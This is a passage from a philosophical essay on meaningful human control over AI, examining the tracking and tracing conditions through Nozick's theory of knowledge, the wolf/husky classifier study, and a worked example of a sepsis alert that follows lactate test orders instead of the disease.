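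Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing. They compare a system that does not track human reasons, however efficient, to a person acting under a phobia or potent drugs. They compare a system that nobody understands and endorses to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not her own.

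### Where the mechanism ends and who owns it

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Even if a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, it does not follow that a product used in hundreds of hospitals is part of anyone's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not argue for this step at length. They write that "if we consider" autonomous systems part of the mechanism, the conditions may provide a basis for an account of control.

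The framework could perhaps do without the extended mind. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also covers responsibility for the consequences of actions, so one could treat the machine's behaviour as a consequence of the decision to use it, as with the coin. The question would then be whether that decision was sound. By treating the machine as part of the mechanism, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can also place requirements on the machine's behaviour, which suits a theory meant to guide designers.

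A related objection is that a theory of one agent may not carry over to many. In the original theory, the person who recognises the reasons is also the one who acts and who owns the mechanism. In a hospital these may be different people. The system may respond to a regulator's reasons, an engineer may be the one who understands it, and a doctor may act on what it shows. From the doctor's side, the software can resemble Judith's implant, since it shapes what she does in response to reasons that are not hers. (Unlike Judith, she knows that it is there.)

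Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise this difficulty and say that the theory must be extended to cases with several people and intelligent subsystems. For tracing, they require only one person with the necessary understanding. An individual therefore still owns the mechanism, even though it is spread over many people and a machine. But that person need not be the one whose reasons the system follows, so the extended theory lacks the unity that made the original convincing. It needs a separate argument that such an arrangement makes anyone responsible.

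It is also unclear where the mechanism ends. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of what counts as one mechanism, and rely on intuition to tell mechanisms apart. Intuition may be enough for a single mind, where most people can see a difference between ordinary deliberation and deliberation with implanted inputs. With a machine, whether the mechanism responds to reasons can depend on where one draws its boundary. The sepsis software alone cannot respond to a nurse's impression that a patient looks ill, but a ward using the same software can if the nurse is able to call a doctor on that impression.

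Later work on the framework defines the "system" broadly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) counts the technology's social setting as part of the system, which for a self-driving car includes the traffic environment and the legal and political infrastructure. This matches how accidents happen, but a broader definition also makes it easier to find some part of the system that responds to the relevant reasons. Fischer and Ravizza do not require an agent to know everything about a mechanism's inner workings, since people deliberate without knowing how their brains do it. The opacity of machine learning therefore does not by itself show that no one can own the mechanism.

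Philosophers also dispute guidance control as a theory of human responsibility. Derk Pereboom and Mele argue that if manipulation removes responsibility, determinism should too, because in both cases the causes of the action lie outside the agent. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* recounts Fischer's answer for Plum, the agent in a series of such cases. In Fischer's view, Plum is not responsible when someone manipulates him directly, because the mechanism is not his own, but he can be responsible if someone only designed him at the start of his life to act in a certain way later. Carolina Sartorio accepts that only the actual causes of an action matter but thinks the theory can do without mechanisms. If she is right, the extension to machines loses its basis, because it depends on the notion of a mechanism.

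The ownership condition is disputed even among people who accept the rest of the theory. Mele describes Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is really responsible for anything. Phil does not think he is a fair target for resentment, so on the original theory he is not responsible for what he does. This seems to let people escape responsibility by changing their opinion of themselves. Fischer replied in 2006 that he was willing to drop the requirement that people accept that they are fair targets for others' reactions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven keep a version of this requirement in their tracing condition, but their wording partly avoids the problem because a person need only be "in the position to understand" that others may hold them to account. A hospital manager who could easily have understood this does not escape responsibility by never thinking about it.

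Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven generally respond to doubts about Fischer and Ravizza's theory by taking no side in the debate about responsibility and using the theory as a starting point, "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". That is reasonable for a set of design requirements, because a hospital can want software that responds to the right reasons, and staff who understand it, without settling the free will problem. It is less satisfactory for the claim that these conditions keep humans morally responsible, since that claim depends on some theory of responsibility being true.

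The original theory's reactivity requirement clearly cannot apply to machines unchanged. Fischer and Ravizza can ask for little reactivity because they think that a person who can act on one reason can act on others. We can't assume this of software. A sepsis alert may respond reliably to a fast pulse but not to confusion, if nobody records confusion in the data it uses. An alert that sounded only for patients already in shock would still show some reactivity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to restate responsiveness for machines, so that the system's behaviour must change with the particular facts and reasons that matter.

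## Tracking: the system must respond to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to a decision-making system that includes the people who work with the software. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement holds no matter how many devices or layers of software separate a person from the final effect, and no matter how efficient the system is or how worthy its goal.

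### What the words require

A system is "responsive" if its behaviour changes when the reasons change. Kozlovski divides this into the abilities to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other, and act on the result. In his example, a hiring system that recommends a candidate on her experience alone responds to a genuine reason but ignores the others. A sepsis alert that sounded at every fever would have the same fault. Kozlovski adds that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single option, and it is then unclear what tracking requires.

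According to Kozlovski, writers on the framework use "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. The reasons must belong to humans, but these can be designers or legislators as well as the person operating the system. The software needs no moral understanding. A sepsis alert, for example, only has to sound when people who understand why a death matters would want it to.

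Which reasons are "relevant in the circumstances" depends on the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a self-driving car to obey all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not the norms that govern how a carer treats a patient. Someone has to decide which norms a system should follow, and the definition does not decide it for them. Two doctors could therefore accept the condition, agree on every fact about an alert, and still disagree about whether it tracks. (Whose reasons should count in a hospital is a dispute of its own.)

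Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not explain "demonstrably and verifiably". On a plain reading, someone must be able to show that the system responds to the right reasons, and others must be able to check. An alert that worked well would still fail this test if its developer let nobody examine it. Researchers are still working out what evidence to collect. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, compares two control modes and examines how objective measurements relate to drivers' experience of meaningful control. That experience could be misleading, because a driver may feel in control of a car that would not detect a cyclist.

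### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1981 proposed an account of what separates knowing something from being right by luck. The traditional account had equated knowledge with justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed with counterexamples that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from tennis. A viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. When she comes back, Federer is serving for the match, so she switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge.

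On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition because she would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost after the rain. The fourth condition goes beyond the first two because it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one. Barrington states the third and fourth conditions in terms of possible worlds. S does not believe P in the closest worlds where P is false, and does believe P in nearby worlds where P is true.

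Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. This is confusing in medicine, where a test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags and its specificity is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. Nozick's sensitivity corresponds to medical specificity, and his adherence to medical sensitivity. From here on, "sensitivity" has its medical meaning, and Nozick's third and fourth conditions are called the condition on false alarms and the condition on misses.

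Becker and Black, introducing a collection of essays on the condition on false alarms, explain it as the capacity of a person's belief-forming method to discriminate between situations where P is true and situations where it is not. This makes the idea easy to apply to machines. A thermometer, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use as an illustration, can discriminate between temperatures without believing anything.

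According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists today reject the condition on false alarms as a requirement for knowledge. Their main reason is that it oddly implies a person can know that he has hands but cannot know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since he would believe he wasn't one even if he were. That objection hardly affects a design requirement, because a hospital alert doesn't need to work in such far-fetched scenarios.

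An objection by Saul Kripke is more relevant. Henry is driving through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Fake barns there are always green and real ones always red, but Henry does not know this. His belief that he sees a red barn passes Nozick's test, because without the real barn he would have seen no red one. His belief that he sees a barn fails the test, because a green fake would have fooled him. Yet he is equally lucky in both cases. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how one describes the fact it is supposed to detect, and the same problem arises for software.

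### Following the facts and following the reasons

Nozick's account of tracking concerns only facts, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add moral reasons. They require that the people who use a system form beliefs that track the relevant facts, and that the system respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and effectively put them into practice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a military system that reports to a commander whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would report children when, and only when, they are there. If the people at the target are young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could in principle treat as a legitimate target, her reasons change, and the system must change its behaviour to track those reasons.

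A hospital's system can fail in either way. It may be wrong about the patient, as it was when the patient died without an alert, or it may be right about the patient and wrong about what to do. For example, software that orders antibiotics whenever it detects sepsis would order them for a man with sepsis who is dying of cancer and has refused further treatment. It would detect the sepsis correctly but fail to respond to the reason for not treating it. An accurate alert sent to a phone nobody carries is also a failure, because it does not put the staff's reasons into practice.

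Whether people's beliefs follow the facts also depends on what they know about the device. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give good results while tracking the wrong property. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relies on the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right property, they write, it must get both wolves and huskies right in "a great variety of possible worlds", with snow or green vegetation.

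They describe the classifier as always right about new pictures, but the original was designed to fail. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

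To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier was wrong about two of the pictures, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with an explanation of each prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background.

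The experiment used a small sample and a planted fault, but more than a third of these trained observers trusted a classifier that ignored the animal, even after seeing two revealing mistakes. Looking at a handful of results is evidently a weak way to verify tracking. Observers did much better when they also saw explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a fault that nobody had planted. They trained a program to classify messages from an internet forum as being about Christianity or atheism. The messages contained clues, such as their authors' names, that would be useless elsewhere. They trained a second version on messages from which people had removed many of these clues. On forum messages that neither version had seen, the first was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would be right half the time, the first was right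 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. Anyone who compared them only on forum messages would therefore have chosen the version that did worse on the web pages.

### An alert that follows the test order

The same thing can happen with a sepsis alert. Lactate can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. Suppose a developer trains a model on hospital A's records, and the model learns to raise an alert based only on whether someone has ordered a lactate test.

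Hospital A has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. Its doctors order the test mainly when they are worried, so 80 of the septic patients and 45 of the other 900 have had it. Hospital B has the same mix of patients but tests 90% of everyone as a matter of routine. The model behaves identically in both hospitals, with these results:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Septic patients with an alert (sensitivity) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
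| Other patients without an alert (specificity) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Alerts that are right | 80 of 125 (64%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Patients without an alert who have sepsis | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

In hospital B, the alerts no longer give staff any information about who has sepsis, because one patient in ten has it both among those with an alert and among those without. A developer who reported only sensitivity could still claim that the model had improved, because that figure is higher in hospital B.

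The condition on misses holds fairly well in hospital B, since nine in ten septic patients get an alert. The condition on false alarms fails. A septic patient who got an alert would very probably have got one even without sepsis, because she would have had the routine test anyway.

In hospital A, the same counterfactual seems true. If a typical septic patient there had not had sepsis, her doctor would probably not have ordered the test, and the alert would not have fired. Someone who considered only the closest alternatives would conclude that the model tracks sepsis, so it matters that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a great variety of possible worlds. Hospital A could start testing nearly everyone next month by changing its admission routine, which makes this possibility less remote than the deceiving demon.

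The accuracy figures from hospital A show how well the alerts matched the disease under one testing policy. They don't show whether the alerts would match the disease or the test order when only one was present, because the two usually occurred together at hospital A. All 45 patients with a test but no sepsis got an alert, and none of the 20 with sepsis but no test did, so the alerts matched the test order in all 65 cases. This pattern was present in hospital A's own records but not visible in the overall accuracy of 93.5%.

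In hospital A, the doctors, not the software, track sepsis. If one counts the doctors as part of the system, the system as a whole does respond to the disease, but it did so before the hospital bought the software. The alert fires for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. It misses the 20 patients nobody suspected, and those are the ones doctors needed help with. The patient on the night ward would have been among them.

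This is an example of Kripke's difficulty. The model is good at detecting when a doctor suspects sepsis but bad at detecting sepsis itself, and in hospital A the suspected and actual cases are mostly the same patients. A test of tracking therefore has to start by stating which fact the system is supposed to follow.

Warning the staff of hospital B would not help either, because the alert there has no connection with the disease and they would have no way to correct it. A new crew would benefit from a warning about the fuel gauge, since it is wrong by a constant amount and a pilot who knows this can correct the reading.

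### How much responsiveness is enough

No sepsis model will be right about every patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out probabilistic systems, but they say people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a given purpose.

Statistics alone cannot determine this threshold. Suppose that hospital A can replace its model with one that catches 95 of the 100 septic patients and raises false alarms for 180 of the other 900. The new model would catch 15 more cases but raise 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra case. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on staffing. In an intensive care unit with a nurse near every bed, nine extra checks would be a small burden. A doctor covering several wards would have to take the time from other patients, some of whom may be just as ill. Kozlovski's point about weighing applies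 here, since two hospitals could consider the same reasons carefully and make different choices without either being mistaken.

The threshold also varies with the setting, even when the reason is the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a service robot should be more responsive to signs of distress in healthcare than in a shop. A developer therefore cannot certify for all its customers that a product tracks human reasons. The hospital has to decide what rate of misses and false alarms it can accept, and this is a moral decision even if it is entered as a number in the software's settings.

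If a system is not responsive enough, people can also change its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in separate lanes where it never meets them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception* uses a related idea, a "moral operational design domain" within which an automated system ought to track the reasons humans have set. When the system leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass to people in an orderly way.

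Hospital B could restore the model's performance to hospital A's level in the same way, by ordering lactate tests only when a doctor suspects sepsis. But it would be giving up routine tests that may benefit patients just to suit its software, and it would still get no warning about patients whom no doctor suspects of having sepsis. It would be better to remove the test order from the model's inputs. In a further experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with no training in machine learning read explanations of the forum program and marked words for it to ignore. Each person took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds, each with new people, the program did much better on the web pages.

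### The commander who breaks the law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also apply the condition to a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it in an unlawful attack anyway to gain a military advantage. On their account, the tracking condition is met because the weapon serves her aims and responds to the features of the battlefield she wants it to respond to, even though it ignores many morally important ones. The tracing condition is also met, because she deliberately carried out an unlawful attack and is to blame for it.

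This verdict suits the purpose of the concept. If bad aims were enough to put a system outside human control, a wrongdoer could claim that nobody had controlled it. If a hospital manager set the sepsis software to alert sooner for patients whose insurers pay more, the delays for everyone else would be her doing because the software would be doing what she wanted. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee good conduct, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call it necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

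But the verdict does not fit the wording of the condition well. The safety of civilians is surely among the moral reasons relevant to an attack, and the weapon does not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite this same defect when they deny that the autonomous weapons of their day are under meaningful human control. The difference is that the commander knows about the defect and accepts it. Tracking can hold in her case only if the "relevant reasons" are the ones she acts on, even though they are bad.

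### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) traces problems of this kind to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and is usually taken to be a fact. A motivating reason is the reason someone actually acts on, and is usually taken to be a state of mind, such as a belief combined with a desire.

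Motivating and normative reasons can differ when people make mistakes. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. People can also misjudge what they have reason to do even when they have the facts right.

The framework's supporters have mostly written about motivating reasons, or something close to them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange the reasons behind an action on a scale from proximal to distal. A car may steer right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, or more distally because she wants to get home and be rested for work. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful but objects that intentions and plans like these are not normative reasons, since a driver can be mistaken at any point on the scale.

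He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theory of responsibility behind it does. An addict with an irresistible craving wants a high and believes that the drug will produce it. Her behaviour responds to these motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would count as in control, and the theory could no longer distinguish her from anyone else.

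The lactate model supports his reading. A doctor in hospital A orders the test because she believes that the patient may have sepsis. The model always follows this motivating reason, even when she is wrong. The normative reason for an alert is that the patient has sepsis, which the model can detect only through her suspicion. Software that learns from records of what clinicians did always risks learning their motives and mistakes along with their good judgement.

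The commander's case is harder to reconcile with the tracking condition. If the condition requires a system to respond to normative reasons, her weapon does not meet it, which implies that a plainly deliberate crime was not under meaningful human control. If the condition concerns motivating reasons, the weapon meets it, but the theory the condition came from no longer supports it.

One could respond that the two kinds of reason do not differ in her case. Some philosophers, called reason internalists, hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations, so a commander who cares nothing for civilians has no reason to spare them. Veluwenkamp notes in a footnote that many people find this hard to accept about a "paradigmatic bad guy". Other internalists avoid the problem by basing reasons on the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, but then a system should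 still not follow the motivations people actually have.

A better response may be that the commander is herself part of the socio-technical system. Fischer and Ravizza hold wrongdoers responsible because their reasoning can respond to good reasons, even when they ignore those reasons. Before she launches the weapon, the commander can recognise the danger to civilians and call off the attack. In that sense the whole system is responsive to a normative reason, and she is to blame for disregarding it. This response preserves both the verdict and Veluwenkamp's reading, but it requires almost nothing of the weapon. Any device, however crude, would meet the condition if used by a sane person who understood it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant the condition to place demands on the machine too.

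Veluwenkamp's reading also affects how tracking bears on responsibility. Some supporters of the framework use tracking to identify who is responsible. If a car follows the driver's intentions, for example, they hold the driver responsible for what it does. This works for motivating reasons, because they are states of mind and every state of mind belongs to somebody. Normative reasons need not belong to anyone in particular. A son has a reason to visit his mother that a stranger does not have, namely that she is his mother. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative. The fact that a visit would make her happy is an agent-neutral reason, because it is a reason for anyone to visit.

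Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, since everyone ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. If they are right, the danger to a septic patient is as much a reason for the developer to act as for the doctor. A system that responds to this danger then responds to everyone's reasons, so we cannot use tracking to tell who is responsible. The argument is weaker if doctors have special duties to their own patients, because those duties are agent-relative. But Veluwenkamp notes that even some opponents of utilitarianism regard many reasons as agent-neutral.

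*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up both arguments. It stresses that a system is not yet under meaningful control if it responds only to whatever happens to motivate the person in charge, and that the framework does not settle whose reasons, or which of their reasons, a system should track.

Veluwenkamp sees three options for supporters of the framework. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the tracking condition. Or they can stop using tracking to decide who is responsible, as he prefers. Tracking would then specify only which reasons and facts a system must respond to, and responsibility for the outcome would depend on tracing alone.

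## Tracing: someone must understand the system and answer for it

If Veluwenkamp is right, tracing alone settles who is responsible, so its wording matters a good deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one of the people who design or use the system meets both parts of a condition:

- Knowledge: she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
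- Accountability: she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account because of those effects and the role she occupies.

One person has to meet both parts of the condition "at the same time". A hospital does not satisfy it by having an engineer who knows the software's faults and a doctor who will answer for the deaths. The engineer has little reason to act on what he knows if he thinks the results are someone else's responsibility, and the doctor does not know there is anything to act on.

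Hille and colleagues found that writers who mention tracing do not always mention its knowledge requirement, and that the meaning of "understanding" in health settings still needs to be worked out. Without the knowledge requirement, a hospital could satisfy the tracing condition by appointing someone to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want someone along the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm.

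### The drunk driver and the pilot

Theorists of responsibility used the idea of tracing long before anyone applied it to machines. A drunk driver who causes an accident may be too drunk at that moment to meet the conditions for responsibility. But she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive afterwards and might hurt someone, and her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged her tea or tampered with her brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person rather than to her.

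The argument depends on what the driver knew when she started drinking. If she could not have foreseen that she would drive, her choice to drink would not make her responsible for the crash. Likewise, the knowledge part of the condition means that a decision to build or use a system can make someone responsible for later harm only if they could have foreseen what the system might do.

When a drunk driver crashes, the person who chose to drink is also the one at the wheel. With an automated system, one person may make the early decision and another may be present when the harm occurs, with software in between. Van den Hoven had already discussed such a case, that of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. When another plane comes dangerously close, the system steers the aircraft to safety and coordinates the manoeuvre with the other plane. Pilots let the system act by default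 because they have only a split second, but they may override it, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden his own system.

Suppose that in an emergency the pilot finds that the system prevents him from doing what he ought to do, so he cannot avoid the collision. He still had a duty to check beforehand that the system would allow him to act as he should, or to have someone check for him. If he could have done this and did not, his responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure. Van den Hoven calls this duty a meta-task responsibility, because it requires people to make sure that they will be able to carry out their tasks.

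A pilot cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them caused a problem he could not have discovered, responsibility traces to that person instead of the pilot. Designers therefore have a matching duty to build the system so that its users can check it without undue difficulty.

Before the night doctor relies on the sepsis alert to find patients who are getting worse, she should ask what share of cases it misses at her hospital, which patients it cannot score reliably, and whether she could tell a low score from a missing one. She can ask this but cannot test the product in the middle of a shift. If the developer keeps the answers confidential, it has failed in its duty. The purchasing manager is closer to the pilot before take-off, because she had the time and means to order a test on the hospital's patients.

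Responsibility can also trace back to whoever set up someone else's choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's discussion of Jim, whom a captain orders to select one prisoner to be shot. If Jim refuses, the captain will have all the prisoners shot. Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain because the threat originates with him. Similarly, when a doctor has to choose which of several wards to visit first, some responsibility may trace back to whoever drew up the rota, though the comparison is loose because nobody at the hospital means any harm.

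### Knowledge in one place, responsibility in another

A system can fail the tracing condition even if its makers know its limits and nobody intends to misuse it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers of a weapon know what it cannot do but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the right decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires, which leaves a responsibility gap.

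The sepsis case can have the same structure. Suppose the developers know that the alert misses four in ten cases at the hospital's threshold, but they think the software only advises and the doctors are responsible for the patients. The night doctor agrees that she is responsible for her patients, but she believes that a patient without an alert is at low risk. The purchasing manager has seen only the developers' figures and regards the purchase as an administrative matter.

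The developers don't fully meet the knowledge part either, because it covers the effects of using the system as well as its capabilities, and these effects depend on the ward. The developers may know the exact miss rate but not that one doctor covers several wards at night and uses the alerts to decide whom to see.

An interview study suggests that many doctors would accept responsibility with fairly little information. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) reports on 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium who were asked to think aloud about hypothetical decision support systems. Almost all wanted the physician to keep final responsibility. To exercise it, they wanted to feel in charge, to have some general information about each suggestion, and to be able to overrule it, but they did not ask to understand how the system had arrived at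 the suggestion.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues compare these answers with the 2018 framework and conclude that the physicians' idea of control is much less demanding than the framework's. For example, the physicians did not ask that anyone on the design side be aware of what the system might do to patients. But the study does not show that the physicians would overrate a real product. They had little experience of such systems, and many doubted the accuracy of the software or the quality of its data.

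The conclusion that nobody in the sepsis case meets the condition also depends on how we read "in a position to understand". The developers of a medical product could surely work out that a bereaved family might blame them. If that is enough, they meet the accountability part of the condition. If they also know how the wards use the alert, there is no gap, and they are simply at fault for not warning the doctors.

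Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must mean something narrower, because otherwise their own example would not be a gap. Perhaps a person is in a position to understand her responsibility only if her role and training give her adequate reason to see it. The developers could reasonably believe that the doctors would manage if the hospital had told them that a doctor examines every feverish patient anyway, but not if they had read reports of doctors relying on the lack of an alert. Likewise, the doctor was in a position to understand the alert if the hospital had given her the miss rate, even if she never read it.

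This reading works for assigning blame but does less to prevent harm, because an unread manual does not help the patient. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) make the accountability part stricter. They require the relevant people to be able to understand what the system can really do, but to be actually aware of their moral responsibility for its behaviour.

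### What would repair the gap

The hospital could start with documentation, because the doctor already accepts responsibility and lacks only the knowledge. She would need figures that fit her decision. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis, and the alert flags 30 of them along with 120 patients who never develop it. It catches 60% of cases, and 80% of its alerts are false, similar to the results of Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the second version of Epic's model. Of the 850 patients without an alert, 20 develop sepsis, or 2.4%, which is about half the 5% average for the ward. Many of those 850 patients have no symptoms, so the risk for one with a fever and a fast pulse may well be higher.

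Written figures may not change what a tired doctor does at night. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore call for training and for research into whether people are able and motivated in practice to do what a system requires of them. At the hospital, doctors could practise on cases that the alert missed. The developers need different training, because they have the figures but do not see themselves as responsible for the outcome. They could visit the wards and review deaths with the staff, and the contract could state what they must tell the hospital.

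Even a doctor who fully understands the alert needs the authority and time to act on what she knows. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They doubt this is enough, because a hospital can penalise clinicians for the extra time and tests an override requires, even when the system allows overrides. The night doctor would need to be able to call in a colleague when she is worried about more patients than she can see, and someone on the clinical staff would need the power to change the threshold.

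### One informed person far from the bedside

As worded in 2018, the tracing condition may be too weak. Suppose the developer's head of safety knows the miss rate, has studied how wards use the alert, and accepts that families may hold her to account. The condition is then met at every hospital she has studied, even if no doctor there has heard of the miss rate. She can improve the next version of the alert, but she isn't on the ward to examine current patients.

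Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do not accept this for medicine. They restate the condition as requiring "at least one but ideally more" people, and add in a footnote that it is not enough to trace responsibility to just any legally responsible person behind the system, such as a lawmaker. Such people cannot account for the specific responsibilities that arise between a clinician, a patient and an AI system, so physicians in particular must hold control and responsibility.

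Since Santoni de Sio co-wrote both papers, the footnote in effect amends the tracing condition for medicine. There is a good case for this, because a doctor owes her patient an examination, an explanation, and a change of plan if the treatment isn't working, and a distant expert can provide none of these. But that argument rests on the duties of doctors, not on the tracing condition, which makes no distinction among the people who design or use the system.

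The amendment could also leave physicians responsible for things they cannot change. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss NarxCare, American software that scores each patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The physician formally decides whether to prescribe. But according to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whom they cite, a physician who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal liability and may lose her permission to practise. She could understand the score, accept her responsibility and think the score is wrong, and still feel unable to prescribe.

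It may be better to apply the tracing condition to each important decision instead of to the system as a whole. The developer's head of safety would have to understand the system and answer for the decision to release it. The clinician who sets the threshold would have to do the same for the cases the system will miss, and the night doctor for the choice of whom to examine. A hospital would have to inform and train more people, but no one could meet the condition on behalf of a doctor she has never met.

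### Understanding an opaque model

The condition may instead be too strong, because nobody fully understands an opaque model. This was part of Matthias's argument for responsibility gaps, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues give a version of it for medicine. They write that hospitals have always divided responsibility among teams, consultants and protocols, but each contributor could in principle explain her part, and others could question it. With an opaque system, the decision has a major cause that none of the responsible people can reconstruct.

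The knowledge part concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have, and does not mention how the system works inside. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug based on clinical trials even if pharmacologists still disagree about how it works.

Some supporters of the framework seem to ask for more than this. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) write that a person who knows nothing about mercury expanding would lack a proper understanding of a thermometer. That looks too strict. A nurse who knows that an oral thermometer gives a low reading after a cold drink understands what matters for her patient, even if she doesn't know what is inside it.

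Omeljančiuk and colleagues treat opacity as a serious problem and ask for knowledge that clinicians can obtain. For software that analyses images, they want clinicians to know at least how well it performed in validation, how it is known to fail, and what kinds of people were in its training data. For decision support systems, they want clinicians to know which variables the software estimates, what assumptions it makes, and whether its output describes a population or the individual patient. The night doctor could learn all this about the sepsis alert even if no one could interpret the model's weights.

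Opacity still makes such knowledge harder to get. A doctor who knew only how accurate the lactate alert was in hospital A would not have known that it would be useless in hospital B. People know only about the failures that someone has looked for. If no one has tested the model on local patients or examined which inputs it relies on, even an expert is not in a position to understand it. That gap is real, but better testing could have closed it.

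This reply works less well for software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that clinicians must know what such a tool may have left out or reworded, since an omission can matter as much as what the note includes. A doctor who knows the tool's miss rate still doesn't know whether today's note leaves out an important symptom. She can find out only by comparing the note with what she remembers of the conversation, which takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

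### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group at Delft that included van den Hoven, wanted to give engineers something more definite than tracking and tracing. The group, made up of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, worked out four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They illustrated these with two scenarios, an automated car and software that scores job interviews, but did not test them on a working system. They regard each property as necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but they do not claim that the four together are sufficient.

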